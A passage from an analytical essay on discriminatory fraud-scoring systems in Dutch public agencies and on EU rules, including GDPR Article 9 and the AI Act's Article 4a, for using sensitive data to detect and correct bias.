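| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, the rule classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with about 18% of the others. This assumes that the rule flagged students within each group at the same rate whatever their background. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because the three inputs also vary within the groups.

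The inputs revealed more about students' backgrounds in combination than separately. Young students were less likely overall to have a non-European background, but those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were far more likely to have one. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a presentation that uses DUO as its example, suggests testing for this by trying to predict ethnicity from combinations of the inputs. DUO could not have done this with its own records.

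Students of non-European descent got more home visits even when their risk score was low, according to the new figures reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The score can hardly explain a difference between students it rated alike, so employees' choices must have widened the gap. Employees used some criteria that, like those behind the score, did not mention origin. They looked at whether someone lived in a student house, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). They also treated living with a brother or an aunt as suspicious, DutchNews.nl reports, although such students are entitled to the larger grant.

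The government set aside 61 million euros for compensation. By then, DUO had scored more than 350,000 students, most of whom were never investigated. To justify the rule, DUO would have needed evidence that the three inputs identified misuse, but it knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 students it had reviewed by hand. Holstege and colleagues write that the algorithm lacked justification.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further than the government. It calls the profiling discrimination by race and also by socio-economic status, since vocational students received higher risk scores. The second claim has less support in EU law, because none of the four equality directives covers socio-economic status. But an audit by ethnic origin alone would miss the disparity it describes.

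### Childcare benefits: nationality as an input

The tax administration paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. It had a good reason to know applicants' nationality, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. The problems came from its other uses of this information.

The main account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). From 2013, the tax administration used a machine learning model to estimate the risk that a new application for childcare benefit was wrong. The model was trained on correct and incorrect applications and combined a few dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Each month, employees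 checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had raised those scores. These applicants usually had to send in documents and could wait longer for their money.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign was not enough on its own for a high score, but combined with other indicators it raised the chance of a check. The authority could document this for the period from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration then dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

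Nationality is not on the Article 9 list, but ethnic origin is, so the authority considered whether nationality reveals ethnic origin. It decided that nationality alone is at most an indication, because people acquire and give up nationalities, and someone with only a Dutch passport may have family from anywhere. Nationality would count as special category data in combination with, for example, a birthplace or a passport photograph. It would also count if the controller wanted to distinguish people by ethnic origin, or could reasonably foresee doing so. The authority found neither here.

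That reasoning predates *Lindenapotheke* and the CJEU's other judgments on inferred data, under which data can count as sensitive even if the inference is uncertain and the controller did not intend to make it. The authority might therefore decide differently today, though it could still cite *Jyske Finans* on country of birth.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision of 25 November 2021, bases the fine on two articles that apply to all personal data. The regulator did not need Article 9. Under Article 6(1)(e), a public body may process data that are necessary for its public task. The Dutch/non-Dutch indicator failed this test because a less intrusive indicator was available. The tax administration could have asked whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or someone else with a valid residence permit. Unlike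 the Dutch/non-Dutch indicator, this is relevant to who is entitled to the benefit. The regulator's alternative still used some information on nationality.

The other provision was the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a), which the authority read as including the ban on discrimination. It found that the tax administration had distinguished between comparable cases, that the distinction had put someone at a disadvantage, and that it had no objective justification.

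The fine of 2.75 million euros covered three violations. The authority fined the tax administration 750,000 euros for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. It imposed fines of 1 million euros each for the indicator in the model and for searches by nationality in investigations of organised fraud, raising both above the normal maximum for discriminatory processing. The finance minister did not contest the findings.

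The fraud searches show that staff can select people by a trait the model does not use. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also had another passport. In 2014, staff asked for data on everyone of Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including people who were also Dutch. The search found 6,074 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefit. A similar search found 363 Bulgarians.

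In July 2017, the head of the tax administration told the regulator that the agency held no data on second nationalities and did not select applicants for checks by nationality. The agency corrected this only in April 2019. It had in fact registered 1.4 million people with a second nationality, though it could not tell how many of them were Dutch. An outsider who relied on the agency's description of its inputs would have been misled for nearly two years.

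Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the fine decision says that many applicants had serious financial problems for years. The authority established unequal treatment by reading the model's scorecards. It did not calculate how much more often families of each ethnic origin were checked, or how much the indicator contributed to these financial problems. In April 2022, it fined the tax administration another 3.7 million euros over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

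### Rotterdam: gender and language skills

Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and officials considered the ranking when deciding whom to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the model. According to WIRED's account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused it in 2021 after government-backed external auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results.

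What outsiders know about the inside of the model comes from journalists. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and WIRED used freedom of information laws to get the code, the trained model and the data behind it. They were also lucky, since officials sent them key information by accident, according to Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. (Feathers writes that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. That overstates it, because tens of thousands is the number of people the city scored.)

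Having the model let the journalists rebuild the system and see how it responded to different people. A second WIRED text, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, says they found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The model used gender directly. For ethnicity, the evidence comes from its use of language ability, as explained in *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an interactive version of the model that shows readers how a score comes about. The software combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, so it could respond to language skills differently depending on a person's other characteristics.

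Language ability is a much more plausible and obvious proxy for migration background than a student's age. In 2021, a member of parliament asked whether variables such as low literacy could indirectly bring ethnic background into a model. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the minister agreed that indirectly related variables can introduce bias and added that they are harder to recognise than direct ones.

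Reconstruction shows how the model treats someone with poor Dutch, but it cannot show how many more people the city investigated from one ethnic origin than from another. Measuring that difference would require data on the ethnic origin of the people in the ranking.

The city would also find it hard to defend the model as necessary. Its inputs included whether someone played sports, and experts told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that it did little better than selecting people at random. Selection could lead to a home visit, where some investigators went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports' description of its method. Small errors cost some recipients part or all of their benefit. If the training data counted honest mistakes on forms as fraud, people with poor Dutch would have looked riskier than they were.

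### Amsterdam: exclusion and bias testing together

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2021 to select social assistance applications for closer review before the city paid anything. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee examined each application it selected. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that none of the 15 was a sensitive variable. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score.

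Besides leaving sensitive data out of the model, the city compared the model's results by age, country of birth and nationality, which it could do only because it had those data for testing. The first version was biased and, according to the blog, wrongly singled out migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others.

Kamiran and Calders proposed one version of this method. In an invented example, a city has investigated 500 Dutch applicants and 500 foreign ones, and found problems with 100 of the Dutch applicants and 200 of the foreign ones. If nationality made no difference, there would be 150 in each group. In training, each Dutch applicant with a problem therefore gets a weight of 1.5, and each foreign one 0.75. Dutch applicants without a problem get a weight of 0.875, and foreign ones about 1.17. Both groups then have the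 same rate of problems in the weighted training data, and the model does not need nationality as an input.

Amsterdam then tried the revised model on real applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to the investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary says that some biases "remained", including one against women. That word is misleading if the blog is right that the bias had changed direction and the model now wrongly singled out women and Dutch nationals. The city scrapped the project.

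Such a reversal is not surprising. Weights that balance nationality in old cases do not balance gender, and may make it less balanced if the two are related. New applicants may also differ from the people the city chose to investigate in the past. The pilot was short, so its estimates are uncertain and part of the change could be chance.

In Amsterdam, access to group data solved only part of the problem, though people who argue against excluding such data often write as if it solved all of it. The city found the bias in testing and again in the pilot, before the system became routine, but it did not find a model that was both useful and fair by the city's own standards.

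### The four systems side by side

| System | Traits among the inputs | How the bias came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO student grants | Age | Surnames and neighbourhoods, then group data from Statistics Netherlands | Apology and 61 million euros in compensation |
| Childcare benefits | Nationality | The regulator read the model's scorecards | Fine of 2.75 million euros |
| Rotterdam welfare | Gender and language ability | External audit, then reconstruction by journalists | City paused the model |
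| Amsterdam Smart Check | None of the sensitive ones | The city's own tests | City scrapped the model |

DUO's system is the clearest counterexample to the exclusion argument. It had no data on origin and no trained model that could have picked up a hidden pattern, yet three ordinary facts were enough to produce a large gap. Amsterdam's system shows that careful exclusion in a modern model does not guarantee equal results either.

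The childcare case, by contrast, is a serious point in favor of excluding sensitive data. Using the sensitive input was itself the violation, so removing it sooner would have ended that violation sooner. The four cases show that exclusion is not sufficient, but they cannot show how much it helps, because nobody published a comparison of any of the systems with and without the sensitive variable.

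In all four systems, an employee handled the case between the score and any decision about a grant or benefit. This probably kept most of the decisions outside Article 22. In August 2025, however, the data protection authority asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against that article, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The human step protected poorly against discrimination. DUO's employees added to the disparity and tax officials searched for nationalities that the model ignored, and an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed both problems.

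The gap at DUO went unnoticed for more than ten years. Amsterdam found its own during a pilot, probably because it checked for one and had the data to do so. Amsterdam also built its system when the childcare scandal was already front-page news, so its caution may have mattered as much as its data.

These four cases don't show how common such results are. Researchers and journalists know these systems well because someone complained, leaked or sued for information, or because the city invited scrutiny. A scoring system that treated everyone alike would have attracted less attention. All four cases also come from the Netherlands, where the statistics office has records of where residents and their parents were born. A lender in another country may have no office that can supply such data.

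Errors also persist in fraud detection for a different reason than in lending. A benefits agency that investigates one group more finds more fraud in that group, and a model trained on the results will direct investigators back to it.

### A wider question in 2026

Dutch institutions are still arguing over what to conclude. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that computer scientists have developed many ways to measure and reduce bias over the past decade, and that public bodies have written their own frameworks for preventing it. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), from a state commission on discrimination (the Staatscommissie), raises the more basic question of whether a government that wants to prevent discrimination should use data to profile citizens at all.

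An agency could instead check people at random, but it would find fewer cases than with a profile that works. Suppose that 2% of students misuse a grant and the agency can make 3,000 checks. Random selection finds 60 cases. A profile that doubles the success rate finds 120, but the other 2,880 students it selects have done nothing wrong. If a fifth of all students belong to a minority but half of those selected do, and misuse is equally common among the selected students in both groups, the agency checks 1,440 honest minority students, compared with 588 under random selection. Removing ethnicity from the profile would not change those numbers if the other inputs produced the same selection.

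## Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

A controller may still need sensitive data to check its model for bias, even if the model can run without them, contrary to what the exclusion argument assumes. In the Dutch cases, Amsterdam could test its welfare model for bias, but DUO could not. The lender is in DUO's position because it has no data on ethnicity and so cannot compare refusal rates between ethnic groups.

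In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) asked whether the GDPR lets an organisation collect sensitive data to check its AI for discrimination. They concluded that it usually does not, and set out the arguments for and against a new exception. The EU has since created one in Article 4a of the AI Act. It covers most AI systems, but several of the objections they described still apply.

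### Why a test needs the trait

In their example, an employer receives thousands of job applications, half of them from people with an immigrant background. Software picks the fifty best letters, and none is from an immigrant applicant. If background made no difference to selection, the chance of this would be 0.5 to the power of 50, or about one in a quadrillion. The result is an obvious reason to investigate, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the employer may have a good reason for its criteria. An employer without data on applicants' backgrounds could not detect the pattern. It needs the data for rejected applicants too, because the same result would be unremarkable if no immigrants had applied.

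Looking for proxies requires the same sensitive data. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) explains that public figures on the ethnic composition of each postcode are probably no substitute, because they describe all residents rather than the people the system assesses.

### Whether the existing exceptions already allow it

Explicit consent is the obvious Article 9 exception to use, but people must be free to refuse. The EDPB considers it unlikely that current or future staff can freely refuse an employer's request. A job applicant may well suspect that leaving the ethnicity question blank will count against her. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that the employer could ask rejected applicants after it has filled the post, when they have less to fear. But if too many decline, the sample will not be representative.

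This can make a test misleading. Suppose the lender approves 60% of majority applicants and 45% of minority applicants, and asks everyone about their ethnicity after the decision. Half of the approved applicants in each group answer. Among refused applicants, 30% of the majority answer but only 15% of the minority do, because they trust the lender less. The approval rate among people who answered is then 71% for the majority and 73% for the minority, so the test shows a slight advantage for the minority instead of the actual gap of 15 percentage points in the majority's favour.

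The other exceptions seemed no more useful in 2023. The exception for legal claims covers actual or imminent disputes, so the lender could not use it to prevent lawsuits that nobody had threatened. The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest, and research and statistics all depend on an EU or national law, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no member state with a law that provided for testing AI systems. The UK had one, as did Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa.

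Several equality law scholars take the opposite view, that data protection law does not prevent collecting data to fight discrimination. One calls for people to "myth bust" the idea that it does. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no detailed argument for the scholars' view, but one is possible.

Consent works reasonably well where the organisation has little power over the person. A dating app, for example, can ask its users an optional question about ethnicity with little risk that they will feel forced to answer.

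Some national laws on research and statistics could also cover bias testing. Paragraph 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows controllers to process special category data for statistical purposes without consent, if this is necessary and the controller's interests considerably outweigh the person's. A German lender that only compares two groups' refusal rates is arguably doing statistics, because the result describes groups. Its case is weaker if it also uses the data to change the model, because recital 162 of the GDPR excludes statistics that support decisions about particular people.

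The boldest version of the argument treats equality law itself as the law on substantial public interest that exception (g) requires. This is appealing as policy, since it would be odd for one law to forbid indirect discrimination and another to forbid the only way of finding it. But it is weak as an interpretation of exception (g), which requires the law to contain suitable and specific measures to protect people's rights, because the equality directives contain no rules on how to store or delete data about ethnicity.

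The drafting history can also be read either way. The Fundamental Rights Agency suggested in 2013 that the future GDPR could "make explicit" that organisations may collect special category data to combat discrimination, but the legislature did not do so. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius take the suggestion as a sign that the agency knew the draft did not allow such collection. But someone who thought the permission was already implied might have made the same suggestion.

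On balance, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius somewhat overstate how far the GDPR blocked testing, but they are right about the ordinary case. A company that wanted to record its customers' ethnicity would have had to rely on a disputed reading of the law and risk a very large fine, so most company lawyers would have advised against it.

### Arguments for and against a new exception

The main argument for an exception is that sensitive data would make discrimination easier to detect. A company could discover before its customers do that its system discriminates. Equality bodies could check companies more easily, and so could researchers if companies gave them access.

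Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius take the arguments against an exception just as seriously. Storing sensitive data can interfere with people's rights even if nobody looks at the data, as both the CJEU and the European Court of Human Rights have accepted for personal data. Databases also leak, and a leaked list of people's religion or sexual orientation can do great harm. Later owners of a database may use it for other purposes. The Dutch population register recorded religion and ethnicity before the Second World War, which helped the German occupiers find Jewish residents. In a much milder case, the Dutch tax administration used its nationality data to search for Ghanaian applicants.

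Balayn and Gürses raise a related objection in a 2021 report on debiasing for the digital rights network EDRi. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote them, such policies may encourage more data collection about "exactly those populations who may be vulnerable to surveillance". Balayn and Gürses also criticise debiasing for treating fairness as a statistical problem and ignoring what the people affected by a system need.

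This is harder to answer than the worry about leaks, because better security does not change who bears the risk. A leaked record of ethnic origin is usually more dangerous for members of minorities than for others. But members of minorities are also harmed most when nobody tests for bias. DUO's students of non-European descent had extra home visits for years, even though DUO kept their origin out of its files.

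Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted that the techniques were ready. Interview studies from 2019 and 2021 had found that many practitioners had no reliable way to collect the data or did not know which groups to compare. They thought an exception would become easier to justify as methods improved. Their doubt about the techniques applies much more to correcting bias than to detecting it. Comparing two refusal rates is simple arithmetic once the data exist, whereas Amsterdam had to abandon its model even after trying to correct it.

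They did not say whether the EU should create an exception, and called it a political decision.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

By then, the European Commission had proposed letting providers of high-risk AI systems use special category data for "bias monitoring, detection and correction". The proposal was in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers are the organisations that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers are the organisations that use it. The draft mentioned pseudonymisation and encryption as possible safeguards, but largely left the choice to the provider.

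The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 with a stricter version in Article 10(5). Providers could use the data only "exceptionally" and had to meet six conditions. The word "monitoring" was removed, which van Bekkum reads as a deliberate choice to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously. Recital 70 described the processing as a matter of substantial public interest, which linked it to the GDPR's exception (g).

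Van Bekkum found two restrictions that made Article 10(5) much less useful than it looked. It covered only biases in the datasets used for training, validation and testing, although a system can also discriminate because of how its algorithm works or where someone uses it. It also covered only providers, so a bank that bought scoring software could not use ethnicity data to check how the software treated its customers. A vendor in another country might know nothing about those customers.

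Article 10(5) was due to take effect in August 2026 but never applied. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing it with a wider provision as part of the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

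According to Recital 9 of the new regulation, the scope is wider because deployers and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause bias. The recital's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect prevent certain groups from using a public service.

According to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission's draft would also have lowered the standard in Article 10(5) from strict necessity, letting organisations process the data to the extent "necessary". In a joint opinion in January, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the wider exception in principle but asked the legislature to keep strict necessity. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to clearly defined cases where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious".

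The regulators got most of what they wanted. The adopted text requires strict necessity throughout. For other AI systems, it does not define particular cases, but the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This condition is easier to meet than the regulators wanted, because a company can describe almost any difference between ethnic groups as a threat to fundamental rights.

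### How strict necessity would work for the lender

The AI Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The lender built its own, so it is both provider and deployer. As a provider, it can use paragraph 1 of Article 4a to look for bias in the data it uses to develop the model, and as a deployer, it can use paragraph 2 to look for bias in its actual refusals. Van Bekkum considers in-house development the easiest case, because one organisation has the data and knows how it uses the system.

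Both paragraphs allow the processing only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum interprets this through the CJEU's case law on data protection, which requires a precisely defined aim and the least intrusive measure that achieves it. A general wish to be fair would not be enough, so the lender should write down what it wants to know, for instance whether it refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another.

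The lender also has to limit the number of people whose ethnicity it records. Statisticians use a power analysis to calculate how large a sample has to be to detect a gap of a given size. Suppose that a fifth of applicants belong to a minority, and that the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the true approval rates are 60% and 45%, it needs a random sample of about 540 applicants. If they are 60% and 57%, it needs about 13,200. A lender with 50,000 applications a month therefore doesn't need to record everyone's ethnicity to look for a large gap. But the smaller the gap it wants to rule out, the more sensitive data it can justify collecting, and Article 4a does not specify how small a gap is worth finding.

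Small groups make this worse. If the lender wants separate results for a minority that makes up 1% of applicants, it needs a much larger sample or has to seek out members of that minority. Disability raises a similar problem, because blindness and depression may affect an application in completely different ways. A single yes-or-no question would hide this, but more detailed questions would be more intrusive.

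### The six conditions

The lender must also meet all six conditions in paragraph 1, which apply equally under paragraph 2.

Under condition (a), the lender may use special category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting bias. If a statistics office can supply the refusal rates for each group, as Statistics Netherlands did for DUO, the lender probably cannot collect its own data on ethnicity. Synthetic data are less of an alternative than the wording suggests because, as Van Bekkum points out, a developer needs a sample of real sensitive data to produce realistic artificial data, and would need the exception for that sample.

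Condition (b) requires technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. The lender could replace names with codes, store the key separately and block the loan-approval software from reading the ethnicity file. A written policy against reuse would not satisfy the requirement for technical limits.

Condition (c) requires that only authorised people have access to the data, that they are bound by confidentiality, and that a record is kept of who looked at what. This is routine in a large bank, but in a company with four developers the same person may build and test the model, leaving little real separation between the two roles.

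Condition (d) bars other parties from receiving the data or otherwise accessing them. This prevents a market in ethnicity data, but it also makes testing harder for an honest lender that wants a university or specialised auditor to do the analysis. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on a controller's instructions is not a "third party", so one could argue that an auditor hired on those terms isn't an "other party" either. The AI Act does not define the phrase, and the opposite reading is at least as natural. A cautious lender would run the auditor's software on its own systems and share only the totals.

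Van Bekkum thinks that condition (d) still allows a provider to receive data from an organisation that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. This seems right for anonymised data. To share data on identifiable people, the sender would need its own legal basis, and sharing them would breach condition (d) if it had collected them under Article 4a.

Condition (e) requires the lender to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the test finds no bias, the lender must delete the data when the retention period ends. This condition protects people against the later misuse that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared, but it may leave the lender short of evidence. The lender can keep the totals, which no longer identify anyone, but nobody can rerun the analysis if a claimant argues three years later that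 the lender compared the wrong groups.

Finally, condition (f) requires the lender to explain, in the records of processing it must already keep under the GDPR, why it strictly needed the special category data and why other data would not have been enough. A regulator can check this condition more easily than the others, and it is probably the best protection against a company that collects data first and thinks of a purpose later.

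Under Article 4a, the lender no longer needs applicants' consent to process ethnicity data for this purpose, but the article does not oblige them to provide the data. Relying on a voluntary question can therefore distort the result as badly as before. The lender could instead estimate ethnicity from names and postcodes. That would also be processing of special category data, which Article 4a can cover under the same conditions, but the estimates would be wrong for many people.

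### The legal basis under Article 6

Article 4a applies "in addition to" the GDPR, so the lender still needs one of the six ordinary legal bases. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible of them, because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias. That was a good argument in 2024, but the AI Omnibus has made it less useful by postponing the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems like the lender's. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so until that date the lender may test for bias, but the AI Act does not require it to.

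Anyone who relies on paragraph 2 also cannot use legal obligation as a legal basis, because the paragraph ends by providing that it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. A private company would normally have to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing discrimination. The CJEU's interpretation of that basis should cover this aim, but people have a right to object to processing based on it. Van Bekkum notes that the data become less representative if too many people object.

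### Paragraph 2 and the missing duty to test

The dating app Breeze has to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum observed that Article 10(5) would not have allowed it to use special category data for this, because dating apps are not high-risk. Article 10(5) also would not have covered the likely causes of the bias, which may have come from the users' own preferences or from the way the algorithm learned from them. Article 4a covers Breeze on both counts, because it extends to all AI systems and models and its paragraph 2 is not limited to bias in datasets.

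It also extends to deployers, so a bank that buys scoring software can now test it on its own applicants. The bank is not allowed to send their ethnicity data to the vendor, but it can tell the vendor that the software rejects one group more often. Whether the vendor acts on this depends mostly on their contract.

Paragraph 2 probably allows repeated tests too. The legislature did not restore the word "monitoring", and condition (e) rules out a permanent file of customers' ethnicity. But nothing in the text prevents the lender from drawing a new sample each year, testing its refusals and deleting the data. Repeated tests would catch a bias that appears only after the system has been in use for some time, as one did in Amsterdam's pilot.

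The statement that paragraph 2 creates no obligation is a concession to companies that did not want a new duty for every AI system. But it concerns only that paragraph, and the ban on indirect discrimination applies whether or not a company has tested its system. Before Article 4a, a company could say with some justification that the GDPR had prevented it from testing its system. That excuse is now much weaker, and a court or equality body may well ask why a company that was allowed to test chose not to.

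Companies still have a reason not to test for bias. A company that tests and finds a gap has created evidence against itself and has to spend money correcting the model, while one that never tests can hope that nobody else has the data to find a gap either. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to test, but it gives the others no incentive to do so.

### Correction that needs the trait at decision time

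Article 4a covers both detecting and correcting bias, which can require very different data. Some correction methods, such as Žliobaitė's procedure and Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, use ethnicity only during development. Both methods fit condition (e) well because the lender can delete the ethnicity data after training.

Other methods need each new applicant's ethnicity, for example to subtract a group average from their income or to apply a separate cutoff. The lender would have to keep collecting the data for as long as it used the model. An exceptional permission would become permanent if lenders could avoid the duty to delete the data by arguing that such a method never finally corrects the bias. The method would also be harder to justify as strictly necessary if one that uses ethnicity only in training would work nearly as well.

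Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on special category data, but it makes an exception for processing under a law on substantial public interest. Article 4a is such a law, so a lender could argue that it lifts the restriction for correcting bias. Even if that is right, the consumer credit directive's ban on using such data in scoring would still apply, and a separate cutoff for each ethnic group would also have to qualify as positive action.

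### What Article 4a does not cover

The exception applies only to AI systems and models, which excludes some of the simplest scoring rules. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. Van Bekkum thinks that simpler software may still qualify depending on the context, and that providers are responsible for determining whether it does. Software that derives its weights from past loans probably counts as an AI system, but a table in which the lender's managers give 20 points for a permanent job probably doesn't.

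DUO's rule was of the second kind. With three inputs and fixed scores, it is unlikely to count as an AI system, so DUO probably could not have relied on Article 4a to check it for discrimination. This is strange, because the harm to students does not depend on whether a person or a program chose the scores. DUO's employees also widened the gap by choosing whom to visit, but an organisation that uses no AI has no exception for checking its staff's decisions for bias. Recital 9 gives some support for testing the whole process where staff act on an AI system's score, since it mentions biases that result from deployers' actions.

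Article 4a also covers only providers and deployers, so the organisations with the most to lose from finding bias have the clearest right to look for it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had hoped that an exception would help equality bodies and researchers. Journalists and campaign groups found the problems at DUO and in Rotterdam, but such outsiders still depend on consent, national research laws or figures that the company chooses to publish.

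Article 4a also may not meet the requirements of exception (g) in the GDPR. The European Union says in recital 9 that the article's conditions ensure compliance, but a recital cannot settle whether they do. According to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, the EDPB and EDPS asked in their joint opinion for more clarity on how the provision relates to Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR.

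Paragraph 1 looks safe from legal challenge because it covers a defined list of high-risk systems and supports a legal duty. Paragraph 2 is more open to challenge because it covers every AI system in the EU and lets each organisation judge whether the bias is serious enough. Someone who objected to a company holding data on her religion could ask a court to refer the question of paragraph 2's validity to the CJEU. The six conditions would be a strong defence, as would the aim of preventing discrimination, which the Charter also protects. The Court would more likely interpret paragraph 2 narrowly than strike it down.

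### Leftover sensitive data and the duty to remove them

The Data Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the AI Omnibus, deals instead with sensitive data that companies collect without meaning to. A company that trains a language model on text from the web will collect posts about people's illnesses, religion and politics. Under *Meta Platforms*, such posts can make Article 9 apply to the whole dataset, and the company cannot realistically ask all those people for consent.

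The Commission proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for processing special category data in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model, with conditions set out in a new Article 9(5). The controller must take measures to avoid collecting such data. If it still finds such data in its datasets or the model, it must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must at least prevent the data from influencing the system's outputs or reaching third parties.

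The two provisions therefore point in opposite directions:

| | Article 4a of the AI Act | Proposed Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5) of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 27 July 2026 | Under negotiation |
| Purpose | Detecting and correcting bias | Developing and operating AI in general |
| Sensitive data | The organisation collects and uses them deliberately | They remain in the data despite efforts to avoid them |
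| What happens to them | The organisation deletes them after correcting the bias | The organisation removes them when it finds them, or blocks their use |

Article 9(5) would bring the GDPR closer than ever to requiring developers to leave sensitive data out. But it would apply only to controllers that rely on the new exception, and it would not make a model lawful just because the sensitive data had been removed. Deleting a sentence in which someone mentions her religion also leaves in place the name, address and shopping history that may reveal it.

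The proposal could make testing harder in practice. A developer that follows Article 9(5) will build filters that delete sensitive data as early as possible, and may later have none left for comparing groups. It could avoid this by keeping a separate, protected sample under Article 4a, if it can show strict necessity. But a company that reads only the GDPR would see an instruction to remove the data, and might not realise that another law allows it to keep some for testing.

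The Council and Parliament may still change the wording in negotiations. Until they agree on a text, a developer that finds unwanted sensitive data in its training set has to rely on the existing exceptions, and Article 4a will help only if the developer wants to use the data to look for bias.

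## Measuring bias without holding sensitive data

Article 4a lets the lender record applicants' ethnicity to test its model, but only if other data would not be enough. Some applicants will also object to having their ethnicity recorded, however strictly the lender guards the data. Both are reasons to compare ethnic groups in ways that leave the lender with little or no data on anyone's ethnicity. Several methods can detect a gap between groups this way, but fewer help to close it.

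### Objections to collecting the data

Records of ethnicity can later be used for a different purpose, as the Dutch population register was under German occupation. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, cites research on many other cases in which population records made it easier to persecute racial or religious groups. Some European states keep few such records. In 2007, France's Constitutional Council held that studies of discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race.

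One question for *Empirical methods for fairer AI*, a CPDP conference session on the DUO audit, was how far a state should record its inhabitants' ethnicity. A state that keeps no such records cannot misuse them, but without the Dutch register of birthplaces, the gap at DUO would have been suspected but not confirmed.

Distrust can spoil the data even if nobody misuses them. When the US Federal Reserve proposed in 1995 to let consumer lenders ask about race, banks warned that the question could deter minority applicants, as Bogen and colleagues report. The banks also had an interest in not having the data, which might have revealed discrimination. The Federal Reserve kept its ban on asking because it still feared that the records would make discrimination easier, although supporters of the change pointed out that this had not happened in mortgage lending.

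The categories may also fit people badly. Fixed lists leave little room for nonbinary people or for those who belong to several groups. If an American mortgage applicant declines to state their race or sex, the lender may guess from their appearance and surname. Erasmus University Rotterdam warns that inaccurate data weaken a bias test and misrepresent the people in it. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of an organisation of queer researchers, adds that people have used data to justify discrimination against queer people. The organisation runs its own surveys, so community members decide what to ask and how to use the answers.

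### What job seekers say they would accept

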